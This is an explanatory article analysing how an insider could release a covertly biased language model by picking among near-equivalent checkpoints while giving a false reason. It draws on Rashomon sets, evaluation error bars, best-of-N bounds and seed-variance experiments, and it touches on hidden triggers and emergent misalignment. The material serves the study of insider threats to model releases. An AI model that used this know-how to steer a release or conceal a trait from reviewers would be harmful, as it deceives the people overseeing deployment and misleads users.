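# Choosing Among Near-Equivalent Model Checkpoints as Cover for Releasing a Biased AI Model

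## Why a developer ends up with many models that score alike

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts step by step. When a release approaches, a developer usually has many finished versions, or candidates, to choose from. Several of them often score within a point or two of each other on the tests the developer uses to decide. Candidates that tie on those tests can still differ in ways nobody tested. For example, one might recommend a particular company's products slightly more often than the others do.

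A trait is a behaviour that differs between candidates and that the release tests do not measure. Biased selection means choosing a candidate because of a trait while giving another reason, such as a marginally better coding score. The person best placed to do this is an insider, meaning someone who uses legitimate access to training, testing or the release decision for an undisclosed purpose. There is no publicly documented case of an AI insider doing this. Whether anyone could, and what effect it would have, depends first on how much choice the ordinary process leaves open.

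### One model from pretraining to release

Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published its data, code and intermediate versions. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3* how they built the 32-billion-parameter version in stages, nearly all of which produced more than one model.

In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and code. An algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch of text, and the software periodically saves a copy of them, called a checkpoint. Pretraining and the two shorter stages after it took about 47 days, so many checkpoints accumulate, and neighbouring ones differ little late in a run. *LLaDA-Image* (2026), a paper by an image generator's developers,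 reports that once training nears a plateau, the scores of nearby checkpoints keep going up and down although their overall abilities are comparable.

The next stage, midtraining, used 100 billion tokens meant to strengthen mathematics, coding and question answering. Ettinger and colleagues tested five candidate mixes of data. The average score rose from 49.7 for the first mix to 53.1 for the fifth, which made the fifth easy to prefer. Deciding how to balance the subjects took more judgement. A model trained on an experimental mix heavy in mathematics, code and reasoning scored 3.5 points higher on mathematics than one trained on the final mix, but 7.8 points lower on multiple-choice questions outside science. Which model is better depends on how much a team cares about each subject.

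The team then ran midtraining twice with different seeds. A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, so the same recipe with a new seed yields a different model.

| Olmo 3 32B after midtraining | Mathematics | Code | Multiple choice, science | Multiple choice, other | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 66.8 | 38.4 | 74.6 | 85.6 | 78.9 |
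| Second run | 65.4 | 39.3 | 74.8 | 85.0 | 78.9 |
| Average of both runs' weights | 69.7 | 39.7 | 75.6 | 85.7 | 79.4 |

Neither run is better at everything, so a developer could justify choosing the first for its mathematics or the second for its code. Overall scores can be even closer. In *Trajectory Soup* (2026), two runs of a smaller model that differed only in the seed for shuffling the data scored 49.49 and 49.55. Ettinger and colleagues did not have to choose between their two runs, because averaging the weights produced a model that beat both in every column. According to *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), the institute had used both approaches in its earlier OLMo 2 family, continuing the smallest model from one of several data orderings and merging several for two larger models.

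Ettinger and colleagues next trained the model on long documents and averaged the last three checkpoints of a single run. They then turned this base model into an assistant through three steps of post-training: finetuning on worked answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check or score well with an automated judge. They repeated these steps under several settings because theory gives little guidance on which setting will suit a given base model. For finetuning the 32B reasoning model, they tried four learning rates, which control how much each update changes the weights. They scored the results, tested the leading candidates with informal "vibe-test" questions, and settled on a weighted average of two of them. For the Instruct models, which answer without a long chain of reasoning, they started reinforcement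 learning from two preference-tuned candidates, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but did better on the vibe test.

A developer also chooses when to stop training. The Olmo team released its 32B reasoning model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, continued the run to 2,300 steps, and released the result as Olmo 3.1. Between the two releases, a score for following precise instructions rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while a score for general chat fell from 74.2 to 69.1. The team stopped there because its computing budget ran out, although performance was still improving.

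These options multiply, so two midtraining seeds, four learning rates and two preference-tuned versions would make sixteen routes through the pipeline, each with several checkpoints. No team trains them all to the end, because each route costs money. Instead, people discard candidates at every stage based on early scores, which don't reliably predict later ones. In *Trajectory Soup*, the branch that led after midtraining did not lead after finetuning. Choices that shape the released model can therefore come months before the release meeting, and a reasonable engineer could often defend more than one option.

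### Averages add more candidates

Weight averaging combines several checkpoints into one model. If θ₁, …, θₖ are the weights of k checkpoints, the combined model has the weights

θ̄ = c₁θ₁ + c₂θ₂ + … + cₖθₖ, where c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ = 1.

Each weight in the new model is a blend of the corresponding weights in the old ones. *WSM* (2025), a paper on training schedules, treats the common methods as special cases of this formula. Equal coefficients of 1/k give a plain average. An exponential moving average (EMA) counts recent checkpoints more heavily. At each update, the software multiplies the old average by a number α just below one and adds (1 − α) times the newest weights. With α = 0.8, the newest checkpoint counts for 20% of the result, the one before it for 16% and the next for 12.8%. "Merging" is a looser term that also covers blends of separate runs, like the two midtraining runs of Olmo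 3.

Averaging checkpoints helps because training is noisy. *Through the River* (2025) describes the optimum as a river along the bottom of a valley. The weights swing from one slope to the other as they move downstream, so the average of several positions is closer to the river than most of the individual positions.

Averaging checkpoints also needs no further training, so it can add many candidates quickly. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's team compared averages over three different stretches of checkpoints throughout a training run and took the best each time. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that the developers tried a range of averages, including one over the 13 checkpoints of a final training window, but kept a single checkpoint as their main choice. Thirteen checkpoints allow 8,178 different plain averages of two or more,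 and unequal coefficients make the number unlimited. Most of these models would be similar to one another, but a person with access to the saved files could produce new candidates in an afternoon.

### When two scores count as equal

A candidate is near-equivalent if it scores within a stated tolerance of the best candidate on the tests used for the decision. Researchers call the set of all near-equivalent models the Rashomon set. The statistician Leo Breiman brought the name into the field in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives the definition in its usual form:

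R = { f in F : Loss(f) ≤ Loss(f*) + ε }

F is the collection of models under consideration, the loss measures error (lower is better), f* is the model with the lowest loss, and ε is the tolerance. Other papers vary this definition. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) compares test error with that of a satisfactory reference model instead of the best one. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) requires models to be close on several measures, each with its own tolerance. That version fits a language-model release well because developers look at many tests at once.

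The mathematics does not fix the tolerance ε, so whoever sets it also decides how many models count as tied. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) mentions a drop of 1–3% in accuracy as typical. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026), a study of cherry-picked models, sets ε at 1% of the reference model's score. Even this strict limit admitted between 39 and 65 models on four small data sets of the kind used for credit and criminal-justice predictions.

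No one can find every model in the Rashomon set of a large network. Heilmann and colleagues explain that researchers approximate the set mostly by retraining from different random starting points and keeping the models that score well enough. A developer's candidates are a similar sample, usually a small one. An insider can pick only from the models the pipeline has produced, even if many others with equal scores are possible.

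Measurement error makes ties more common. Suppose a candidate answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly. Those questions are a sample of all that the test's makers might have asked, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the standard error, the typical size of this sampling error, when each answer is simply right or wrong:

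SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000) ≈ 0.0126, or about 1.3 points.

If a second candidate of similar ability takes a separate sample of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is √2 times that of a single score, or about 1.8 points. The scores must then differ by about 3.5 points (1.96 standard errors) to be distinguishable at the 95% confidence level. The gaps between the two Olmo runs, none above 1.4 points, would fall below that threshold.

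Developers can detect smaller differences by giving both candidates the same questions. An easy question then helps both, so part of the luck cancels out. In Miller's formula, the reduction in error depends on how closely the two models' results correlate across questions. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference shrinks to that of a single model, and the 3.5 points become about 2.5. Wang (2025) examined more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and arrived at the same figure as a rule of thumb for many tests. Averaging each model's results over several attempts at every question narrows the margin further. For a model at 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a coding test with only 164 questions, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference at 11 points with separate samples, 8 with shared questions, and 2 to 4 with shared questions and repeated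 answers. The gain tends to be larger for models that resemble each other, as candidates for one release do.

Some ties therefore result from a limited testing budget, and a team that tests carefully will break them. Published error bars may be too narrow, though. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If that held in the example above, the true threshold would be roughly 4 to 6 points rather than 2.5. Even perfect measurement would leave some ties, because a team could know for certain that one candidate is 0.3 points better at mathematics and still reasonably regard the two as interchangeable.

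### Arbitrary, open and hidden preferences

In biased selection, the developer releases a model that the training pipeline really did produce, without editing the weights, adding doctored examples to the training data or swapping files. An auditor who went through the data, code and training logs would therefore find nothing wrong. The deception is in the developer's explanation for choosing that model. The developer may truthfully report that the candidate scored higher on code, but falsely claim that this score decided the choice.

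Two innocent kinds of choice can look the same from outside as deliberately choosing a biased model. The first is an arbitrary choice, where a team takes the candidate that finished first, or the one that leads by a fifth of a point, without further thought. Heilmann and colleagues describe picking one model from a Rashomon set based only on similar performance as "an arbitrary decision" that can have significant consequences. Users get whatever traits come with the model, though the team didn't select for them.

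The other is an openly stated preference. *Interpretable Machine Learning* points out that the lowest loss is not always the best reason to deploy a model, and Heilmann and colleagues list interpretability, fairness and robustness among the other criteria people may use. Ettinger and colleagues preferred shorter answers during preference tuning, accepted lower mathematics scores in exchange, and reported doing so. The record of a small Tamil model, *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), discloses more. Its developers fixed a selection rule in advance but found that no checkpoint satisfied it. They waived one failed item, named it, and reported that the first author made the final choice. In both cases, readers can see what was decided and may disagree with it.

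Unlike someone choosing arbitrarily, an insider with a hidden preference must know, or at least suspect, which candidate has the trait. Learning this takes private testing or a measurement that colleagues ignored. The insider can then argue for that candidate as any other engineer might, by citing a favourite vibe-test result or proposing to give code more weight than mathematics.

The three choosers differ in what they would have done with different candidates. If the trait had appeared in the other candidate instead, the arbitrary chooser would have picked the same model as before, and the insider would have switched to the other one and found a reason for it. The open chooser would have switched only if the announced criterion favored the other model. A single release shows only one choice from one set of candidates, and any of the three could have made it.

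## What theory says selection can and cannot achieve

An insider who picks among finished candidates can gain only from differences that training has already produced. The gain depends on how many candidates there are and how widely the trait the insider wants varies among them. Breeders have long used this arithmetic to select plants and animals. Machine-learning researchers have extended it to best-of-N sampling, in which a program draws N answers from a language model and keeps the one that scores highest. The same formulas hold when the candidates are models instead of answers and the insider ranks them by the desired trait.

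### How far the top candidate stands out

Suppose that the trait follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), that each candidate is an independent draw from it, and that the insider can measure the trait exactly. Write F(x) for the probability that one candidate's trait is x or lower. The highest of N candidates is x or lower only if all N are, which has probability F(x)^N. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, N·F(x)^(N−1)·f(x), where f is the density for a single candidate. The expected maximum is the average of x under this new density. For a trait measured in standard deviations from its mean, DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions for the Mean*, write it as

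E[max] = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx,

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution.

For N above 5, the integral generally has to be computed numerically. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) lists the expected gap between the highest and lowest of N draws. Because the bell curve is symmetric, the expected maximum is half that gap. For 100 draws, it is half of 5.015, or 2.51. For larger pools, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the expected maximum as (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴, which gives 3.24 for N = 1,000.

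| Candidates (N) | Expected top candidate, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance that a random pick is at least that high |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 1 in 8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1 in 16 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 1 in 49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1 in 165 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | about 1 in 1,700 |

The first few candidates bring most of the gain. Going from 10 to 100 adds 0.97 standard deviations to the expected best result, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.73. By DasGupta and colleagues' figures, the best of even a million candidates would be expected to reach just 4.86 standard deviations above the mean. The gains shrink because the tail of a bell curve thins out faster and faster. About 1 draw in 6 lies more than one standard deviation above the mean, 1 in 44 more than two, and 1 in 740 more than three. Each further standard deviation therefore takes a larger multiple of candidates than the last, and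 every candidate costs money to train.

A common rule of thumb approximates the expected maximum of N draws as √(2 ln N). DasGupta and colleagues advise against it except for enormous N, because it gives 2.80 for 50 draws when the true value is 2.25. Using it to estimate what an insider could do with 50 candidates would overstate the effect by about a quarter.

### A hypothetical release

In an invented case, a developer has 30 candidates, and 10 of them pass the release tests. When users ask for a product recommendation, the candidates name a certain company in 50% of answers on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across candidates. Whether a candidate passes the tests is unrelated to how often it names the company.

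An insider who favours the company picks whichever of the ten candidates names it most often. On average, that model names the company in 50 + 1.54 × 2 ≈ 53.1% of answers. Over 10 million such answers, the company gets about 308,000 more recommendations than it would from an average candidate. The gain varies because some pools contain a more extreme candidate than others. A formula from Balakrishnan and colleagues puts the standard deviation of the maximum of ten draws at 0.59, or about 1.2 points here.

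If all 30 candidates had been eligible, the expected top would have been 54.1%, so the release tests lower it by about one point. If a looser tolerance let 20 candidates pass instead of 10, the expected top would rise to 53.7%.

No single user would notice a rate of 53.1%, and an auditor who saw only the released model would have little evidence of deliberate selection. A team that ignored the trait and picked one of the ten candidates at random would release a model with a rate at least that high about once in 16 releases. The rate is informative only when compared with those of the rejected candidates, and even then, an honest team would pick the candidate with the highest rate a tenth of the time.

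The insider also has to find out which candidate is the top one. Breeders have the same problem, because they see a plant's yield in a trial and not its genes. *Resource Allocation for Maximizing Prediction Accuracy and Genetic Gain of Genomic Selection* states the basic rule:

gain = intensity × accuracy × standard deviation.

Intensity is how far the selected checkpoints score above the average candidate, in standard deviations, which is 1.54 on average for the best of ten. Accuracy is the correlation between the measurement and the true value. If the insider's private test has a correlation of 0.8 with the true recommendation rate, the gain falls from 3.1 points to 1.54 × 0.8 × 2 ≈ 2.5 points, or 246,000 recommendations.

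An accuracy of 0.8 requires a large private test. Accuracy here is the correlation between the candidates' test scores and their true values, which equals σ/√(σ² + s²), where σ is the true standard deviation between candidates and s is the standard error of the test. If σ is 2 points, s must be 1.5 points to reach 0.8. For a rate near 50%, that takes about 1,100 independent test questions per candidate, or 11,000 for all ten. With only 100 questions each, the correlation drops to 0.37 and the expected gain to 1.1 points. Running the 11,000 tests costs a developer little, but it is a deliberate act that may leave a trace in the computing logs.

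The insider will also tend to overestimate how much the chosen candidate favours the company, because the top score reflects partly real bias and partly luck on the test. In the example, the winner scores about 53.8% on average, while its true rate averages 52.5%. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) describes the same effect in a search for the gene most closely correlated with weight loss, where the winning correlation tends to shrink when someone repeats the study.

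### How much information a choice carries

Picking one of N options conveys at most log₂ N bits of information, which is 3.3 bits for 10 candidates, 6.6 for 100 and about 10 for 1,000. A single lower-case letter can carry up to 4.7 bits, so an insider choosing among a thousand models can convey about as much of their intent to the product as they could in two letters of text.

A second limit is that if an outcome has probability p under random choice, it has probability at most N·p when an insider always picks the checkpoint with the highest trait value among N. The trait's density is f under random choice and N·F^(N−1)·f under biased selection, so the ratio of the two is N·F^(N−1). Because F is a probability and cannot exceed 1, this ratio never exceeds N.

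The Kullback–Leibler divergence turns this comparison into one number by averaging the logarithm of the ratio over the models that the insider would release. Since the ratio is at most N, the divergence is at most ln N, a limit that Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) use in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*. Substituting u for F(x) gives the exact value for a continuous trait:

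D = ∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) ln(N u^(N−1)) du = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

For ten candidates this comes to 1.40 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), or 2.0 bits.

For several years, papers on best-of-N sampling treated this formula as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. As N grows, the best draw becomes almost certain to be the better answer. The divergence can never exceed ln 2, but the formula keeps growing. The bound is loose when draws often repeat and nearly exact when every outcome is improbable. Their proof assumed finitely many possible outcomes and no tied scores. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gave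 a second proof that allows infinitely many outcomes and, under a milder condition, ties. It converts any set of scores into draws from an exponential distribution, which makes the calculation easy.

Mroueh also converts the divergence into a limit on the trait itself. If the trait's tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ, selection cannot raise its expected value by more than

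σ √(2(ln N − (N − 1)/N)).

For ten candidates the limit is 1.67 standard deviations, only slightly above the 1.54 that an insider gets by taking the top one.

Few insiders would fully control the choice. Russo and Zou give a bound that also covers partial control: the expected shift is at most σ√(2I), where I is the information about the trait that the choice uses. A choice made without regard to the trait has I = 0 and produces no expected shift. Choosing the highest of N independent candidates gives I = ln N. If an insider can only shortlist the top three of ten, and a colleague then picks one of them at random, I falls to ln(10/3). The exact expected shift is then 1.07 standard deviations, or 2.1 points in the hypothetical release. That is more than two-thirds of the shift the insider would get by making the final decision alone.

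### Common quirks and rare triggers

Some traits are either present or absent. If half of all training runs produce a certain quirk, the chance that at least one of ten candidates has it is 99.9%. That chance falls to 65% if a tenth of runs produce the quirk, and to just under 10% if one in a hundred do. An insider with a small pool can therefore expect to find a common quirk but would need luck to find a rare one.

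A hidden trigger is an extreme case. It is a specific input, such as an unusual phrase, that switches a model into behaviour it otherwise doesn't show. Suppose that one run in a million happens to produce the trigger an insider wants. The probability that 100 runs contain one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0001,

or about 1 in 10,000. An even chance would take roughly 693,000 runs. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the same result in terms of information. Restricting a random draw to some subset of outcomes costs the negative logarithm of that subset's probability. For one in a million this is 19.9 bits, three times what a choice among 100 candidates can supply. The article makes a similar point about best-of-N sampling, which suits only a small amount of optimization because the divergence grows with the logarithm of N. Matching the 10 nats that OpenAI's researchers typically reached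 with reinforcement learning would take about 60,000 samples.

The insider's odds improve if any of a thousand different triggers would do. If each trigger independently has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a given run, the probability that at least one appears in 100 runs is nearly 10%. The insider must then find it by trying inputs on every candidate, without knowing what to look for.

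For the same reason, selection cannot produce large shifts in an ordinary trait. In the hypothetical release, a model that named the company in 70% of answers would lie ten standard deviations from the mean, and no realistic pool would contain one. Selection can only pick the most company-friendly model that training happened to produce. To get a model that training would almost never produce by chance, the insider has to change the training or edit the weights, which can leave evidence.

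### Traits that affect the test scores

The example assumed that the trait was unrelated to performance on the release tests. Suppose instead that candidates that favour the company tend to do worse on the tests, with a correlation of −0.5. If the top 10 of 30 pass, their test scores average about 1.06 standard deviations above the pool's average. On the trait, they average about 0.53 standard deviations below the pool and differ less from one another. The passing candidate that most favours the company is only about 1.7 points above the original 50%, compared with 3.1 before, so the tests remove nearly half the gain even though nobody was checking for the trait.

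With a correlation of +0.5, the same tests help the insider. Passing candidates tend to lean towards the company, and the one that leans furthest is expected at about 53.8%. Even an honest choice among them would favour the company by about one point on average. A release threshold therefore protects against traits that make a model worse at tested tasks, but not against traits that come with better scores.

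Selecting for one trait can also change others unintentionally. *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* gives the breeders' rule that the response in a second trait equals the response in the first multiplied by the correlation between them. If favouring the company and disparaging its competitors have a correlation of 0.5, choosing the model that most favours the company out of ten increases disparagement by 0.77 standard deviations. This side effect might please the insider, or it might draw attention to the model.

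### Heavy tails and clustered candidates

The distribution may not be a bell curve. If it has heavier tails, extreme values are more common and the best of N lies further out. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the shape of the tail with a parameter θ and shows that the expected maximum grows at most in proportion to (ln N)^(1/θ). For a bell curve θ is 2, which gives the slow growth in the table. For an exponential distribution θ is 1, and the top of 100 candidates lies 4.2 standard deviations above the mean instead of 2.5. Tails heavier than exponential have θ below 1.

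In a small pool the distribution's shape matters much less, because ten candidates rarely include an extreme one. The exponential distribution raises the expected top of ten only from 1.54 to 1.93 standard deviations. The expected gain also has a ceiling for independent draws from any distribution with a finite standard deviation. Mroueh shows that another measure, the chi-squared divergence, is at most (N − 1)²/(2N − 1) for the best of N. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected gain is then at most (N − 1)/√(2N − 1) standard deviations. That is 2.06 for ten candidates, so in the hypothetical release the insider's expected gain could not exceed 4.1 points under any distribution with the same 2-point spread. For 100 candidates the ceiling is 7.0 standard deviations, so the distribution's shape can matter more.

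Heavy-tailed errors in the insider's measurements have the opposite effect. If a private test is occasionally very wrong, the candidate with the highest score may be the one with the largest error. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* shows that, in reinforcement learning with a limit on divergence, heavy-tailed errors can allow excellent measured scores with almost no true improvement. An insider could mostly avoid this by repeating the test with new questions. The harm is also limited if the errors are bounded. By Mroueh's argument, if a test is never off by more than ε, its errors change the expected gain from choosing among ten candidates by at most about 1.4ε.

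A more serious problem with the simple calculation is that real candidates are often closely related. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run share most of their training history and probably most of their traits. Researchers handle this by splitting each candidate's trait into a part shared by all candidates and a part of its own. *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* does this for embryos from the same parents, with half of the variance in each part. Selection has no effect on the shared part, so the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between any two candidates. In the hypothetical release, the gain of 3.1 points falls to 2.2 if ρ = 0.5, as with the embryos, and to 1.0 if ρ = 0.9.

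*Maxima and near-maxima of a Gaussian random assignment field* (2020) applies the same technique to a problem in pure probability and calls it "outsourcing" the common component. Independent candidates are close to the best case for the insider. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) cites a standard inequality showing that, for normally distributed values, smaller differences between pairs of values cannot raise the expected maximum. If a list of 30 candidates consists of ten nearly identical checkpoints from each of three runs, the insider has about three real options, and the best of three is expected to be only 0.85 standard deviations above the mean.

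For the same reason, the thousands of weight averages that someone can make from 13 checkpoints add much less than one would expect from their number. If a trait changed in a straight line as the weights moved from one checkpoint to another, an average could never be more extreme than the most extreme checkpoint in it. The straight-line assumption is only approximate, since the average of Olmo's two midtraining runs beat both runs on every group of tests.

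### When the insider shapes the pool

The discussion so far assumes a fixed set of candidates. An engineer who decides which runs to start or continue has more influence. *Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles* lists three ways breeders speed up progress: measuring more accurately, choosing from more candidates, and shortening the time between rounds of selection. An engineer can use all three in a training pipeline, where the model chosen at one stage becomes the starting point for the next.

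Suppose that midtraining and post-training contribute equally to the 2-point standard deviation in the example, at about 1.4 points each. An insider who picks the top scorer of ten candidates after midtraining, trains ten new versions from it and picks the top scorer again can expect a gain of 4.4 points. Choosing once among 20 finished candidates would give an expected 3.7 points. The two-round calculation assumes that the first gain survives the later training and that the insider can measure it early. Both assumptions are doubtful, because early scores predict later ones poorly. The calculation also assumes that colleagues accept the insider's explanations for both choices.

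Differences between training recipes could matter more than repeated rounds of selection. According to *Optimizing selection based on BLUPs or BLUEs in multiple sets of genotypes*, the breeders' formula strictly applies only to selection within a single population. Candidates trained on different data mixes are more like several populations, each with its own average. If one mix happened to produce models that named the company in 56% of answers on average, an insider who argued for that mix by citing its coding scores would gain six points before choosing a checkpoint. The limit based on log N would still apply to a choice between mixes that colleagues had proposed, but not if the insider had designed the mix to make models name the company more often, because the trait would then come from the design of the data rather than from selection.

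Choosing a model is therefore harder to separate from tampering with one than the formulas imply. Even the random seeds may not be drawn fairly, since researchers have shown that someone can tamper with the randomness used in training. If an insider controls how the candidates are produced, the number of candidates no longer limits how far the released model can differ from one produced honestly.

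## Experiments on how much near-equivalent models differ by chance

An insider's gain from selection is proportional to how much the trait varies between candidates. In the hypothetical release, company recommendations had an assumed standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Researchers can measure this variation by training the same model several times, changing only the seed, and testing the resulting models on something other than the training objective.

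### 278 small models with nearly the same loss

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, built an artificial world for such an experiment. It contains 5,175 cities with fixed positions on a map. The training text refers to each city only by a code such as p_6400 and consists of geometric statements, for instance that the distance between two cities is 728. It never gives coordinates, so a model has to infer the map from these statements.

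They pretrained a six-layer transformer, a very small version of the architecture behind most language models, 278 times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. They then finetuned every model on a new task, giving the angle between two line segments that each connect a pair of cities. In each finetuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test mixed the two groups, so a model needed to place all the cities on one common map to do well. An answer within 10 degrees counted as correct.

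The final pretraining losses were within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Guessing gives 0.06. Models that had never seen a statement linking the two groups reached at most 0.20, so Yang and Park counted only scores above 0.205 as generalization. By that standard, 216 of the 278 models failed to generalize. Of the rest, 47 scored up to 0.30, 12 between 0.30 and 0.40, and 3 at least 0.40.

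Choosing the model with the lowest loss would rarely have found one of the best 15. Models with lower loss tended to generalize better, but loss explained only 17% of the variance (a correlation of −0.41). The 27 models with the lowest losses included two of the best 15, and a random group of 27 would include one or two. Accuracy on new questions of the same kind as the finetuning examples was also a poor guide. The median model scored 0.89 on these questions, and many models that failed on the mixed questions scored as high as models that passed.

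Yang and Park did better with a more specific measurement. They used a simple linear readout of each pretrained model's internal activations to check whether the answer to the new task was already present before finetuning. The top tenth of models by this measure included 7 of the best 15, so about a quarter of that group was among the best 15, compared with 5% of all models. An engineer who privately ran a test like this would know something about the candidates that colleagues comparing losses would not.

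Small differences in loss within the 5% band do not explain the spread. Yang and Park finetuned each of 266 runs from the checkpoint where it first reached a loss of about 0.96, and generalization still ranged from 0.078 to 0.453. Scores from these checkpoints correlated at 0.84 with scores from the same runs' final checkpoints, although some runs reached the matched loss after 230,000 steps and others only at the end, after 656,000. Checkpoints from the same run therefore share much of what it learned by chance, which supports treating them as closely related candidates rather than independent draws.

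### Pretraining seeds and finetuning seeds

A release pipeline uses a new seed at several stages. To compare the effects of the pretraining and finetuning seeds, Yang and Park took seven of their pretrained models and finetuned each one 14 times with different seeds. The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in the 98 results, and the rest was between finetuning runs of the same model. The 89.9% figure is probably too high, because they had chosen the seven models to span the range from worst to best. With 43 randomly chosen models and ten finetuning seeds each, the pretraining seed accounted for 73.6%.

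Pretraining is also the most expensive stage to repeat. If a developer pretrains once and finetunes many times, all the candidates share the effect of the pretraining seed. On this task, that makes ρ = 0.736 in the formula for related candidates, so an insider who could choose only among finetuned versions of one base model would have an expected gain of √(1 − 0.736) ≈ 0.51 of what independent runs would allow.

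Neither the starting weights nor the data order set by the pretraining seed made a run good on its own. Yang and Park paired the starting weights from each of ten runs with the data orders from the other nine, and pretrained all 90 new combinations in full. A run's original score did not predict how its starting weights would do with other data orders (correlation −0.12) or how its data order would do with other starting weights (0.02). If other traits behave the same way, an insider who saved a seed that once gave a useful result could not expect it to work again after colleagues reshuffled the data.

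To check on real text, Yang and Park used Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, two small language models, each publicly available in ten versions with different seeds. They taught each version invented facts about which city each person lives in and which country each city is in. They then tested whether it could name a person's country, which required combining two facts. For 160 of the 400 people, no training example had combined them. Scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the ten versions of Pythia-160M and from 0.30 to 0.54 across those of Pythia-410M. Each score comes from a single finetuning run, so these ranges include some variation from finetuning.

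The Pythia experiments mainly tested whether the models' internal activations explain the differences. Yang and Park finetuned a weak version of the 160M model while pulling its activations towards those of a strong version, which raised its accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40. As a control, they pulled the activations towards the weak model's own earlier state, which raised accuracy only to 0.26. In the artificial world, they also trained weak models to copy a strong model's outputs. This raised the agreement between the models' top predictions from 81% to 83–84% but did not improve generalization. Two base models can therefore give much the same output on ordinary text and still respond differently to later training.

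The experiment is limited as evidence about biased selection because the task is artificial, Yang and Park do not know whether the result holds for much larger models, and they measured a capability rather than a bias. A sevenfold range in one kind of generalization does not imply a similar range in how often models recommend a company.

*Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) summarizes a 2020 study in which D'Amour and 39 colleagues retrained image classifiers, medical systems and language models, usually changing only the starting weights. The versions performed almost identically on the standard test but varied much more, in some cases ten times more, on "stress tests" such as pixelated images or pictures from a different type of camera. They called this pattern underspecification. Yang and Park also cite a 2020 study by McCoy, Min and Linzen, which found that versions of BERT, an early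 language model, generalized very differently despite similar test scores. In 2024 Jordan reported that training runs with nearly identical results on familiar data could differ widely on unfamiliar data.

### Behaviour across seeds in language models

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how often finetuned models carry out harmful requests. They finetuned two small open models on ordinary instruction data, using five seeds for each combination of model and data set, and tested every checkpoint on 440 unsafe requests. In the largest difference they describe, a one-billion-parameter Llama model finetuned for four passes through the data fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

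Part of this gap is measurement noise, because the models chose their words partly at random. If all five models had been identical, this randomness would have given their scores over 440 requests a standard deviation of at most 2 points, and the highest and lowest scores would typically have been less than 5 points apart. The observed gap of 9 points is well above that, but it is also the most extreme of many comparisons. Developers usually test for harmful answers before a release, so they would have a good chance of noticing a difference this large.

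Finetuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) finetuned 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, using two seeds, and compared them with versions trained on secure code. Two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. For example, Llama-3.1-70B's score on a ten-point alignment scale fell by 0.99 with one seed, which was not statistically significant, and by 2.06 with the other. One significant and one insignificant result do not prove that the seeds differ, and two runs are too few to estimate the spread. Still, a team that had tried only one seed could have reached the wrong conclusion about three of the 12 models.

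Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, compared data sets and training recipes for finetuning models to reason in Greek. When they trained one configuration three times with different seeds, its accuracy scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. They estimate that training variation was about twice the sampling error, which they give as ±3.4 points for a test of 1,000 questions.

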